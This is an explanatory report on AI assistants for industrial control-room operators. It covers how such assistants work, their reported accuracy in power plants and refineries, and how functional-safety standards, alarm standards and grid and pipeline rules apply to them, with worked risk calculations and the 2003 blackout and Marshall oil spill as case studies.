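# AI assistants for control-room operators in critical infrastructure: what safety standards and regulators require

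## What does an operator's AI assistant do, and what rules can bind it?

An operator assistant is AI software that gives industrial control-room operators information about the plant or suggests what to do next. Power stations, electricity grids, pipelines, waterworks and chemical plants are starting to try such assistants. Most new ones are built around a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. In advisory use, a person reads the assistant's answer, decides and acts, and the software itself changes nothing in the plant.

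In this report, "operator" means that person, and "plant owner" means the company that runs the facility and is responsible for its safety, although several laws use "operator" for the company.

### The control room

In a plant that processes natural gas, the raw gas arrives with liquid in it and passes through a separator, a vessel in which the liquid settles to the bottom and the gas leaves at the top. If the liquid rises too far, the gas can carry some of it into a compressor downstream and wreck the machine. To prevent this, a sensor measures the liquid level, a controller compares it with a target (the setpoint), and a valve on the liquid outlet opens or closes to move the level toward the target. The sensor, controller and valve form a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the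 loop as the basic unit. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

The control system runs the plant's many loops together. Operators use its screens to follow the process and change setpoints. A single site such as a refinery usually has a distributed control system. Pipelines and power grids, whose equipment is far apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which brings readings from remote sites into one control centre.

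When the loop fails to hold the separator's level, the control system raises an alarm. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. Written procedures normally set out that response. Plants can fall far short of this. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires there in 1994.

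Automation has made the operator's job easier but also more uneven. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how operators respond to alarms, describes long stretches of monitoring with little to do, until an alarm suddenly makes the operator essential. The alarm systems, procedures and displays meant to help at that moment do not always do so. Vendors hope their AI assistants will provide the missing help.

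If nobody brings the level down, a separate automatic system, called a safety instrumented system, should act. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the separator, it might do this by shutting the inlet. NIST notes that designers often keep the safety system independent so that a control system failure does not disable it, and that they traditionally left the two unconnected. Some newer plants integrate them, but the safety system must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. Engineers quantify how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and an operator's response to an alarm can be one of those safeguards.

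The usual map of all this equipment is the Purdue model, which sorts it into levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives a recent version:

| Level | What sits there | In the separator example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, outlet valve |
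| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that moves the valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screens and alarms |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Maintenance planning, company reports |

According to CISA, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, perhaps with data exported from the plant. An operator assistant fits that pattern poorly because its user works at level 2 and it needs alarms and measurements from levels that office software doesn't normally access.

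### How an assistant produces an answer

The high-level alarm on the separator sounds. The operator types a question: why is the level high, and what should I do next?

A language model on its own has no information about this vessel. Its training text may have included textbooks on separators, so it could give a reasonable general answer, but the operator needs one specific to this vessel. The assistant therefore first collects the procedure for this alarm, the drawings, the present level and the valve position. It adds these to the question and sends it all to the model, which uses this material to write its answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

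*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes how an assistant can use live data. The operator enters a question on a dashboard. The software collects current sensor readings, calculates further quantities from them, and adds a description of the facility's state to the question before the model responds. One sample question asks whether it is safe to increase reactor power, so an operator might rely on the model's answer when making a safety decision.

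An assistant can make mistakes before it generates any text. It has to match plain language to the right instrument, and *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (2025) argues that it cannot safely inspect a machine's state until it does so reliably. Naming conventions differ from plant to plant, and documentation lags behind changes to the hardware. "The level" could mean the control system's sensor, the safety system's sensor or a sensor on an adjacent vessel. The assistant may also retrieve conflicting documents, such as two revisions of the same procedure. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that retrieved text may be irrelevant or contradictory and may confuse the model.

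The model builds an answer piece by piece from likely continuations, and nothing in that process checks whether the answer is true. Developers usually add some randomness, as CISA points out, so the same question can produce different answers. False statements are worded as confidently as correct ones. The assistant might report that the separator's outlet valve has stuck when the readings show it moving, or recommend a bypass line that this vessel does not have.

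The best evidence from a working plant comes from Fu and Gabriel (2026), engineers at the turbine maker GE Vernova. Their paper, *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describes an assistant now in use at two gas power plants and two earlier prototypes that they abandoned. In the first prototype, a model that reads images reconstructed a plant's control logic from a 6,979-page printout. Only about half of the connections it reported across the full document matched the real logic, although individual pages had looked plausible enough to encourage the team. Its accuracy on equations was 75% on a 100-page sample but 36% on the whole document. Some errors dropped a "not" from a condition, which reverses its meaning. The team then learned from controls engineers that the design software could export the same logic directly, and loading that export took less than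 ten seconds.

The second prototype let a language model plan its own searches of the control logic. It occasionally answered without looking anything up, and when the team repeated a question it often retrieved different evidence. In the version that went into service, fixed software retrieves the evidence, and the model interprets the question where simple rules cannot and explains what the software found. If a name is ambiguous, as with one block name that occurs in more than 150 places in a single turbine's controller, the assistant lists the candidates and asks which one is meant. On 40 test questions, this design scored 94% for correct answers, against 85% for the self-planning one. Another language model marked the answers and the questions all centred on one alarm, so the scores are useful for comparing the two designs but are little guide to accuracy in the field. Fu and Gabriel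 also accept that the wording of an answer can contain errors even when the retrieved evidence is right.

### What plants use assistants for

Document search is the most modest use. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that the oil company TotalEnergies has two such tools. MILAa extracts failure modes, downtime and the success of past repairs from technical reports, and JAFAR lets staff ask questions about documents in a chat. The users are mainly engineers, who have more time to open the original document than an operator has during an alarm.

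An assistant that explains alarms is used at the control desk. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) gives plant engineer Thomas Klein's account of a trial in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that cracks heavy oil. AI models worked offline, using past events, alarms and plant diagrams to prepare guidance for more than 300 instrument points, and the refinery's experts checked and approved the guidance. For the separator, guidance like this would explain what had caused the alarm before and which response had worked best. Klein thought the guidance was most valuable to newer operators.

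The same pilot included predictive models, which forecast trouble from measurements. One warned of steam pressure dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators acted on at least two of its alerts. The refinery dropped another, which predicted with 75% accuracy when to switch drums, because the decision also depended on conditions outside the model. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a customer speaking at the vendor's own user conference. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) dates the product's commercial release to April, two months before Klein described the alarm guidance as still under evaluation.

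Fault diagnosis requires more from the software, because it has to identify which of several possible causes occurred. Fu and Gabriel replayed an automatic shutdown from October 2025. The control logic showed which conditions could have triggered it, including a disagreement between the commanded and measured positions of a compressor valve. Archived measurements then confirmed that this disagreement was the trigger. The command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. Diagnosing the separator alarm takes the same two steps. A stuck outlet valve, a surge of liquid from upstream or a faulty sensor could have caused it, and no document can show which of them happened tonight. Fu and Gabriel had no field measurements of operator speed or plant reliability, so it is still unknown whether such help improves either.

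The fourth use is suggesting steps, such as checking the outlet valve and then reducing the flow into the vessel. Vendors are building this kind of help into the control systems that run plants. For example, Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* advertises built-in troubleshooting and guidance.

An assistant that suggests steps is close to one that takes them. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes a model that may change approved setpoints, run checked procedures or order a controlled shutdown. Honeywell has demonstrated AI agents that act on the operator's behalf at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). That demonstration was a proof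 of concept and went beyond advisory use.

### Which rules bind, and how firmly

Many documents appear to set requirements for a plant owner who installs an AI assistant, and they differ greatly in legal force.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Its force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, under powers from a statute | Binds in the same way, usually in more detail |
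| Licence condition | The regulator that licenses the plant | Binds the holder of that licence |
| Consensus standard | A committee of experts from industry and elsewhere | Binds when a law, licence or contract adopts it; often the measure of good practice even when none does |
| Voluntary guidance | An agency or industry body | Does not bind by itself |

Old and general laws can apply to new software. Britain's regulations on major accident hazards, known as COMAH, require companies to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, whatever technology they buy. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers safety functions that rely on a person's response, a situation close to the separator example. It lists the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and regulations such as COMAH. It lists IEC 61511 and IEC 62682, the standard on alarm management, under a separate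 heading, "Relevant Good Practice".

Consensus standards cause the most confusion because the same standard can be optional in one place and compulsory in another. The simplest way to make a standard compulsory is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names the standard and so makes it part of the law. US pipeline safety regulations incorporate consensus standards this way, as the definitions reproduced on FindLaw show.

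Standards can also become binding in a less obvious way, through legal requirements to follow good practice. US chemical-plant rules oblige employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but let them choose which published practices to follow. Under OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), a memorandum from the US workplace safety agency to its regional offices, inspectors presume a violation if an employer departs from an applicable "shall" in a standard it has adopted, though the employer may explain why its own approach works. Departing from a "should" creates no such presumption. An employer that breaks its own stricter inspection procedures may also face a citation. The memorandum covers the design, maintenance, inspection and testing of equipment, so it does not settle how far the same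 test applies to software that only advises an operator.

British law has a category between standards and guidance notes, the Approved Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the law. Companies may choose another way, but if a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant part of the code, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied by other means (HSE, 2024). Ordinary HSE guidance does not have this effect. Companies need not follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it.

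The documents that deal most directly with AI in control rooms tend to be the least binding ones in the table. CISA and its partners "encourage" owners of critical infrastructure to act on their principles. NIST's guide is also advisory, and NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened work on the next revision in January. Neither document binds a private plant owner unless a law, a licence or a contract requires compliance.

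In legal texts, "operator" can mean the company rather than the person in the control room. HSE's *Human Factors Delivery Guide* (2016) uses the word this way when it sets out the COMAH duty on "every operator". The US gas pipeline regulations (eCFR) define an operator as a "person" that transports gas, and "person" includes corporations. The definitions reprinted by FindLaw call the individual at the desk a "controller", a word engineers also use for the device that moves the valve. So when the control-room rule from PHMSA, the US pipeline safety agency, requires "an operator" to develop control room management procedures, the company is responsible for developing them.

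## When does advice to an operator count towards plant safety?

Engineers who count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard have to quantify how reliable that response is. An assistant that influences the response changes that figure, even if the software never moves a valve. The rules for counting the response as a safeguard come from functional safety standards, most of which predate language models.

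### How the standards divide up risk reduction

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment and people carrying out a protective function correctly when needed. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Neither standard specifies how safe a particular plant must be, so the owner's engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without safeguards, compare that with the frequency the owner can tolerate, and divide the necessary risk reduction among the safeguards.

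Many process plants do this with layer of protection analysis. The team picks one accident, such as liquid from the separator reaching the compressor, and lists the initiating events that could start it. It then lists the protection layers, which are independent safeguards that can each stop the accident alone. Each layer gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. The team multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities to get the frequency of the accident. If the result is too high, the owner adds a layer or makes an existing one more reliable.

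*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the final report of the Process Safety Leadership Group, uses a very similar vessel as an example. British regulators and industry formed the group after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005. High level in the group's separator can result from a level sensor that reads low, a controller or valve that fails with the outlet closed, an operator who loses concentration while controlling the level by hand, or a low-level trip (an automatic protective shutdown) that closes the outlet without cause. The group deliberately leaves safeguards against high level off this list so that the team thinks about causes first.

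An automatic safety function's required failure probability determines its safety integrity level (SIL). There are four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

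These bands apply to functions that the plant needs no more than about once a year. Functions in frequent or continuous use have limits on failures per hour instead.

A SIL also governs how engineers develop the system. They can estimate how fast hardware wears out, but software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can generally put a probability on such faults. It therefore requires methods for avoiding and controlling them, and lets a developer who meets every requirement claim the target figure. A language model fits this scheme badly, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody wrote a specification for each answer.

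### When an operator's response earns credit

IEC 61508 allows a person to form part of a safety-related system. HSE's *Control systems*, an older guidance page, puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at 0.1 in a well-designed system. It gives 0.01 as the best achievable figure, which applies only where the plant owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps them under review.

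A plant owner can usually claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and the operator's response to it. Up to that limit, HSE treats the alarm and response as a "low integrity" safety function. If the owner claims more, they become a safety instrumented system that includes the operator. *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from EEMUA, a British-based association of industrial equipment users, uses the same limit. Above it, the whole function, including the operator's action, has to meet SIL 1 or higher.

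The first condition for the tenfold credit is that the alarm and the operator's response are independent of whatever started the event. Suppose the separator's level sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller closes the outlet valve to raise the level, the vessel fills, and an alarm that uses the same sensor does not sound. An assistant that reads this sensor will also report a low level. The alarm therefore needs its own sensor, and the operator needs a way to stop the flow that does not depend on the faulty control loop.

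In its simplest form, the analysis gives no credit to an alarm in the control system if a failure of that system started the event. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* relaxes this where the owner can demonstrate sufficient independence, but then allows the control system to count only once as a layer. Some companies have a policy of not counting two functions that share a logic unit. The group applies similar reasoning to people. If an operator's mistake started the event, the cautious approach is to assume the same operator will also fail to respond correctly to the alarm.

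The operator must also have enough time to notice the alarm, work out what it means and act before it is too late to bring the process back to a safe state. Typing a question and reading the answer uses up some of that time.

HSE's older page summarises the conditions in EEMUA's alarm guide for safety-related alarms, which are those credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten. Each alarm needs a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and the operator must be trained in it. The alarm must stand out from the others, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active. The owner must also state and verify the operator workload and performance it assumes.

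The word "invariant" is hard to apply to an assistant that writes each answer afresh. If the operator needs a generated explanation to know what to do, the alarm probably did not deserve safety credit. Guidance like Honeywell's trial at Port Arthur fits better, because the refinery's experts approved the text before any alarm sounded. Explanations generated live are easier to justify for the many alarms on which the owner claims no risk reduction.

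Companies vary a good deal in how much credit they take for an operator's response to an alarm. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, reported that some allowed none and others allowed a factor of 100. Stack and Delanoy of Dow Chemical wrote in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that study teams often find it difficult to judge the right credit, and they developed an assessment method to make the judgement more consistent. Logerot questioned in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* whether plants do enough to ensure that the response works 90% of the time. HSE's guidance on alarm functions leaves open what reliability to assign to an operator. The 0.1 probability of failure is a convention, and a plant that has never timed its operators' responses has little evidence of meeting it.

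### What the alarm standards require

Two closely related standards govern alarms in the process industries, whether or not the owner claims safety credit for them. They are the international standard IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation in the United States. IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including alarms from the safety instrumented system.

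Under both standards and HSE's guidance, every alarm needs a defined response and enough time for the operator to complete it. An event that needs no action should go into a log so that it doesn't distract anyone. IEC 62682 also requires the owner to sort alarms into classes. Alarms that protect against a major accident usually belong among the "highly managed alarms", which need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than other alarms.

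These duties continue after the alarm goes into service. HSE expects owners to monitor alarm rates, operators' response times and workload, and the number of repeat and nuisance alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* links nuisance alarms and alarm floods to the operator's probability of failure on demand, so an owner who claims safety credit for one alarm, with a probability of 0.1, is also relying on nuisance alarms and floods from the other alarms being kept under control.

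An assistant's explanation of an existing alarm must match the documented response to that alarm. If the assistant recommends something else, the operator loses time choosing between two instructions. When the owner revises the procedure, the assistant's copy must change the same day.

Some assistants also produce their own warnings, such as the predictive alerts at Port Arthur. If such a warning appears on the control system's screens and calls for action, it seems to count as an alarm under IEC 62682, whatever the vendor calls it. The owner would then have to assign it a priority, a class and a defined response. The standard's wording may not cover a warning on a separate tablet, but that warning still takes up the same operator's attention.

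### The separator in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the level control fails in a way that fills the vessel 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. (HSE would not accept a much lower failure rate for an ordinary control system, since its limit of one failure in 100,000 hours is about one in eleven years.) The probability that the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm is 0.1, and the probability that the automatic trip fails to shut the inlet is 0.01.

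0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or 1 in 10,000

Suppose operators now have an assistant that gives wrong advice in 5% of these events. They follow the wrong advice 60% of the time, and the response fails whenever they do. These failures make up 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 of all events. Suppose also, for now, that the assistant makes no difference in the remaining 0.97, so operators fail as often as before.

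0.03 + (0.97 × 0.1) = 0.127

The operator's response has become less reliable, and the owner can no longer justify the tenfold credit. But this calculation leaves out the benefit of right advice, which is why the owner bought the assistant. Suppose the operator gets right advice in 95% of events, and it prevents half of the failures that would otherwise have occurred. The failure probability in those events drops from 0.1 to 0.05. The total failure probability now has three parts: the operator follows wrong advice, the operator ignores wrong advice but fails anyway, or the operator gets right advice but still fails.

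0.03 + (0.02 × 0.1) + (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.0795, or about 0.08

| Assumptions | Operator failure | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | 10,000 years |
| Wrong in 5% of events, right advice rescues nothing | 0.127 | 7,900 years |
| Wrong in 5% of events, right advice rescues half | 0.08 | 12,600 years |
| Wrong in 10% of events, right advice rescues half | 0.109 | 9,200 years |

The same assistant can make the plant safer or more dangerous, depending on three rates: how often its advice is wrong, how often operators follow wrong advice, and what share of failing responses good advice rescues. At a 5% error rate, the assistant has to rescue about 28% of failing responses to avoid net harm. If it rescues half, it does net harm once its error rate exceeds about 8.5%.

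The result also depends on how good the operators were beforehand, so an assistant that helps a struggling control room can harm an excellent one. In a control room that has earned HSE's best figure of 0.01, the same assistant raises operator failure to about 0.035 if right advice prevents half of the original failures. Even if right advice prevented all of them, the figure would be 0.03, three times the original, because following wrong advice would cause more failures than right advice prevented.

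Someone has to measure these rates in conditions close to a real alarm, because test questions can't measure them. Fu and Gabriel's assistant scored 94% on 40 questions, but that score doesn't show how often an operator under pressure would act on its errors. The averages may also overstate how much the assistant helps. The events that confuse it, such as two sensors that disagree, are likely to confuse the operator too, so good advice may be missing when it could have prevented a failed response.

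An owner who claims a failure probability of 0.08 is also claiming a risk reduction of more than ten, which falls in SIL 1. According to HSE, every element that the safety function needs is then part of the safety-related system, and supporting software needs the matching integrity, so the assistant would have to meet IEC 61508. An owner who makes no claim avoids that requirement but cannot ignore the harm, because wrong advice can still raise the existing response's failure probability above 0.1. For now, it is prudent to claim nothing for the assistant's help and to include its errors in the analysis.

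### Advice that reaches two layers

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. An assistant can make their failures dependent even if it isn't connected to the safety instrumented system.

Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that the separator's level sensors have drifted. It advises the operator to treat the alarm as false and have the trip bypassed to avoid a needless shutdown. If one in ten of the wrong answers that operators follow is of this kind, both layers of protection, the operator and the trip, are lost in 0.3% of events. In another 12.4%, the operator fails but the trip still works 99 times in 100.

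0.1 × (0.003 + 0.124 × 0.01) = 0.000424 accidents a year

That is one accident in about 2,400 years, more than four times the rate without the assistant, even though the trip's hardware is just as reliable. If correct advice prevents half of the failed responses, the rate improves only to one in about 2,700 years, because about 80% of the remaining risk comes from the rare answers that defeat both layers.

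A single error by the assistant can also affect both the initiating event and the response. The assistant might recommend the change in flow that raises the level and then, minutes later, explain the alarm using the same mistaken assumption about the plant. The Process Safety Leadership Group's caution about operators recovering from their own errors seems a sensible model here. An assistant whose advice may have started the event should get no credit for diagnosing it.

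The operator's check of the assistant's advice may be a weaker safeguard than owners claim. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* finds that checking often reduces risk less than people expect, and that operators may be reluctant to check one another. A check is most useful when it uses different evidence, such as the reading from a separate level gauge. Rereading the assistant's answer adds very little. People who authorise bypasses should work from documents and measurements that did not come through the assistant.

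### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI

The main document on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

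The report gives an example classification with two scales. The first, usage level, depends on the AI's role in relation to a safety function. The right-hand column below applies this scale to the separator.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where AI can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to shut the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, with no automatic decisions by AI | A model diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor |
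| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model searches the trip's design for errors |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Advice makes the plant need the trip more or less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation to prevent any effect | A chat tool for office staff with no role in operations |

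The second scale is the technology class. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are insufficient, but extra methods can close the gap. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 states that deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III, and language models are deep learning models.

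The methods a plant owner needs depend on both scales. Existing methods suffice for Class I at every level and for every class at level D. At levels A to C, the owner has to assemble an appropriate set of requirements for Class II, and according to the report, no adequate set is known for Class III.

An owner therefore has a strong reason to put an operator assistant at level D. Under the report, aids for a human supervisor, such as a simulator that shows the consequences of different decisions, can be classed at level C or D. But level D depends on segregation, which the report illustrates with software isolation such as a sandbox. A sandbox keeps the program away from the trip, but the program's advice can still reach the safety function through the operator. If the owner has credited that operator's response, level C is more accurate. If the owner also wants credit for the assistant's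 contribution, the role starts to resemble A2.

At levels A to C, the classification permits learning only during development, so an assistant that keeps adjusting its model from operators' feedback would not fit level C.

The assistant's design also affects its classification, because TR 5469 lets different components of one system fall into different classes. A reviewer could examine much of the fixed retrieval software in Fu and Gabriel's final version by ordinary methods, which leaves a smaller part of the system in the difficult classes. An assistant whose model plans its own searches lacks this advantage.

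According to the report, human supervision may not reduce the risk enough and may add new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

TR 5469 also leaves a gap for operator assistants. IEC 61508 recognises three steps in reducing risk, in order of priority: safer design, protective devices, and information for users. TR 5469 covers AI in protective devices but provides no method for AI used in the other two. An owner can use its classification to think about an assistant, but it gives no procedure for showing that the assistant's advice is good enough.

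### Where the new standards stand

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. AI and functional safety specialists are writing it jointly, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard against a faulty AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It has no separate category for advice to an operator. Work on Part 1 began in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

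The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. The 2025 draft applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It makes no such provision for Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. A note states that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but that the standard does not consider the related human factors requirements in detail.

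The final votes on Part 1 and Part 3 (software) of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC (2026) still classed both parts as in development. Part 3 will have a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that contributes to the British committee's work, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition remains current, and an owner who wants to put a language model inside a credited safety function has no settled standard to build it to.

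## What do grid, pipeline and chemical-plant rules already require?

A plant owner who claims no safety credit for an assistant still has to follow the sector's rules on what operators see, read and practise. Regulators wrote the main rules for grids, pipelines and chemical plants before language models existed, and none mentions AI. They can still apply to an assistant because they cover the information operators rely on, whatever software supplies it. Regulators have said little about how each duty applies to an assistant, so the answer is mostly inference.

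### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. According to *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, three high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had gone out of service after touching trees. FirstEnergy's operators took no action, unaware that their alarm system had stopped working.

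According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server that ran it failed. The system moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff received automatic pages about the servers but did not tell the operators. When they restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarms were still frozen, but the IT staff did not check with the control room.

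Most of the control system still worked. It collected valid measurements and passed them to neighbouring organisations, so the operators could have followed the grid by paging through their screens if they had known they needed to. They took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. As more calls came in, the operators discounted them based on their outdated picture of the grid. The paper charts also misled them, because the pens kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line.

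Bad data also disabled the state estimator at MISO, the organisation that oversaw the region's grid. A state estimator calculates the condition of a whole network from its measurements, and it cannot reach a solution if its record of which lines are connected is wrong. A line belonging to another Ohio utility tripped at 14:02. The loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, but it contributed to the estimator's failure, and MISO could not fully identify FirstEnergy's trouble until 16:04.

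NERC writes North America's grid reliability standards. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and excludes "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The task force's earlier report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, had identified one of these omissions, FirstEnergy's lack of procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

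### What the grid standards require

Two mandatory NERC standards now deal with such failures. TOP-010 applies to the companies that run transmission networks and to balancing authorities, which match supply to demand. IRO-018 applies to reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003. When NERC asked the federal energy regulator, FERC, to approve the standards, it listed the blackout report among the documents it had considered.

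Both standards require a procedure for judging the quality of real-time data, showing that quality to the operator and resolving problems with whoever supplies the data. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of suspect data: a value outside its normal range, a reading that has not updated on time, or a manually entered value that replaces the measured one. A colour or a flag on the display can warn the operator.

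Transmission companies and reliability coordinators have a similar duty for the analysis behind their real-time assessments, which examine the grid's present state and what would happen if it lost a line or a generator. They must have criteria for judging the quality of that analysis, such as whether a calculation converged and how far its results differ from the measurements, and they must show that quality to the people running the grid.

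The standards' most direct response to the 2003 blackout is to require an alarm process monitor, a program that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires one for transmission companies and balancing authorities, and its *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018) requires one for reliability coordinators. The monitor must keep working when the alarm software stalls. Under IRO-018, having no monitor is a severe violation.

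Grid companies already have tools that can be tested against these duties. aLLarMa, from the electricity research institute EPRI (2026), answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data and picks out the critical alarms. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects machine-learning tools to give control-room staff recommendations in real time, according to its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

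Suppose an operator asks an AI assistant how heavily a line is loaded. The control system shows the reading in a warning colour because it is ten minutes old. If the assistant quotes the number without the warning, it omits the data-quality information that the standards require the company to show. This implies that the assistant has to include every data-quality flag in its answer.

The duty on analysis would apply if the company used the assistant's output in a real-time assessment. Such use would be hard to justify, because a language model's text has no equivalent of a converged calculation. It would be easier to justify using the assistant to explain results that the state estimator has already produced, as long as the assistant also reports when the estimator has failed.

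It is less clear whether the assistant needs its own failure monitor. The standards require one for the alarm processor, a term that may not cover an assistant that reads a copy of the alarm list. But if operators rely on the assistant's ranking and stop looking at the original list, a stalled assistant leaves them unaware of new alarms, as FirstEnergy's operators were. The failure could also be harder to notice, because an assistant with a frozen data feed can still reply that there are no critical alarms.

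A good monitor would send a test alarm through the whole chain at regular intervals and confirm that the assistant reports it. Checking only that the program is running would not be enough, since FirstEnergy's restarted server passed a check like that. NERC's standards don't require such a test, but the need for one follows from FirstEnergy's failure.

State regulators are also starting to look at reliance on AI. Utility Dive (2026) reported in September that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and found that their "growing dependency" on it was a risk.

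### The Marshall oil spill

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Operators in Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Canada, did not find out for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that 843,444 gallons of crude oil escaped. Enbridge pumped 81% of that oil into the broken line during two attempts to restart it.

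The company's leak-detection software raised an alarm when the amount of oil entering the line didn't match the amount leaving it. The operator then consulted an analyst, who decided whether the alarm was valid. The analyst on duty that evening blamed column separation, a gap that forms in the oil when the pressure drops. Soon afterwards the alarm cleared by itself, as leak alarms did after any shutdown, because the oil had stopped flowing.

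The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the alarm returned within eight minutes. A second analyst gave the same explanation. Enbridge's procedure required a shutdown if the staff could not close the gap within ten minutes, but an operator pointed the shift lead to an unapproved draft that allowed more time. They pumped for about an hour. By then the flow into the line had reached 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal at the far end had received 71,062 gallons in total. The operator said that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

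On a call at 6:35 a.m., the analyst told the shift lead that the alarm was "false" because column separation made the software unreliable. That software was the one system Enbridge had installed to find leaks. The supervisor agreed to try starting the line again, and it ran from about 7:20 to 7:52. Afterwards the operator told a colleague at the terminal that it looked like a leak to him. An employee of another utility reported oil in a creek at 11:17 a.m.

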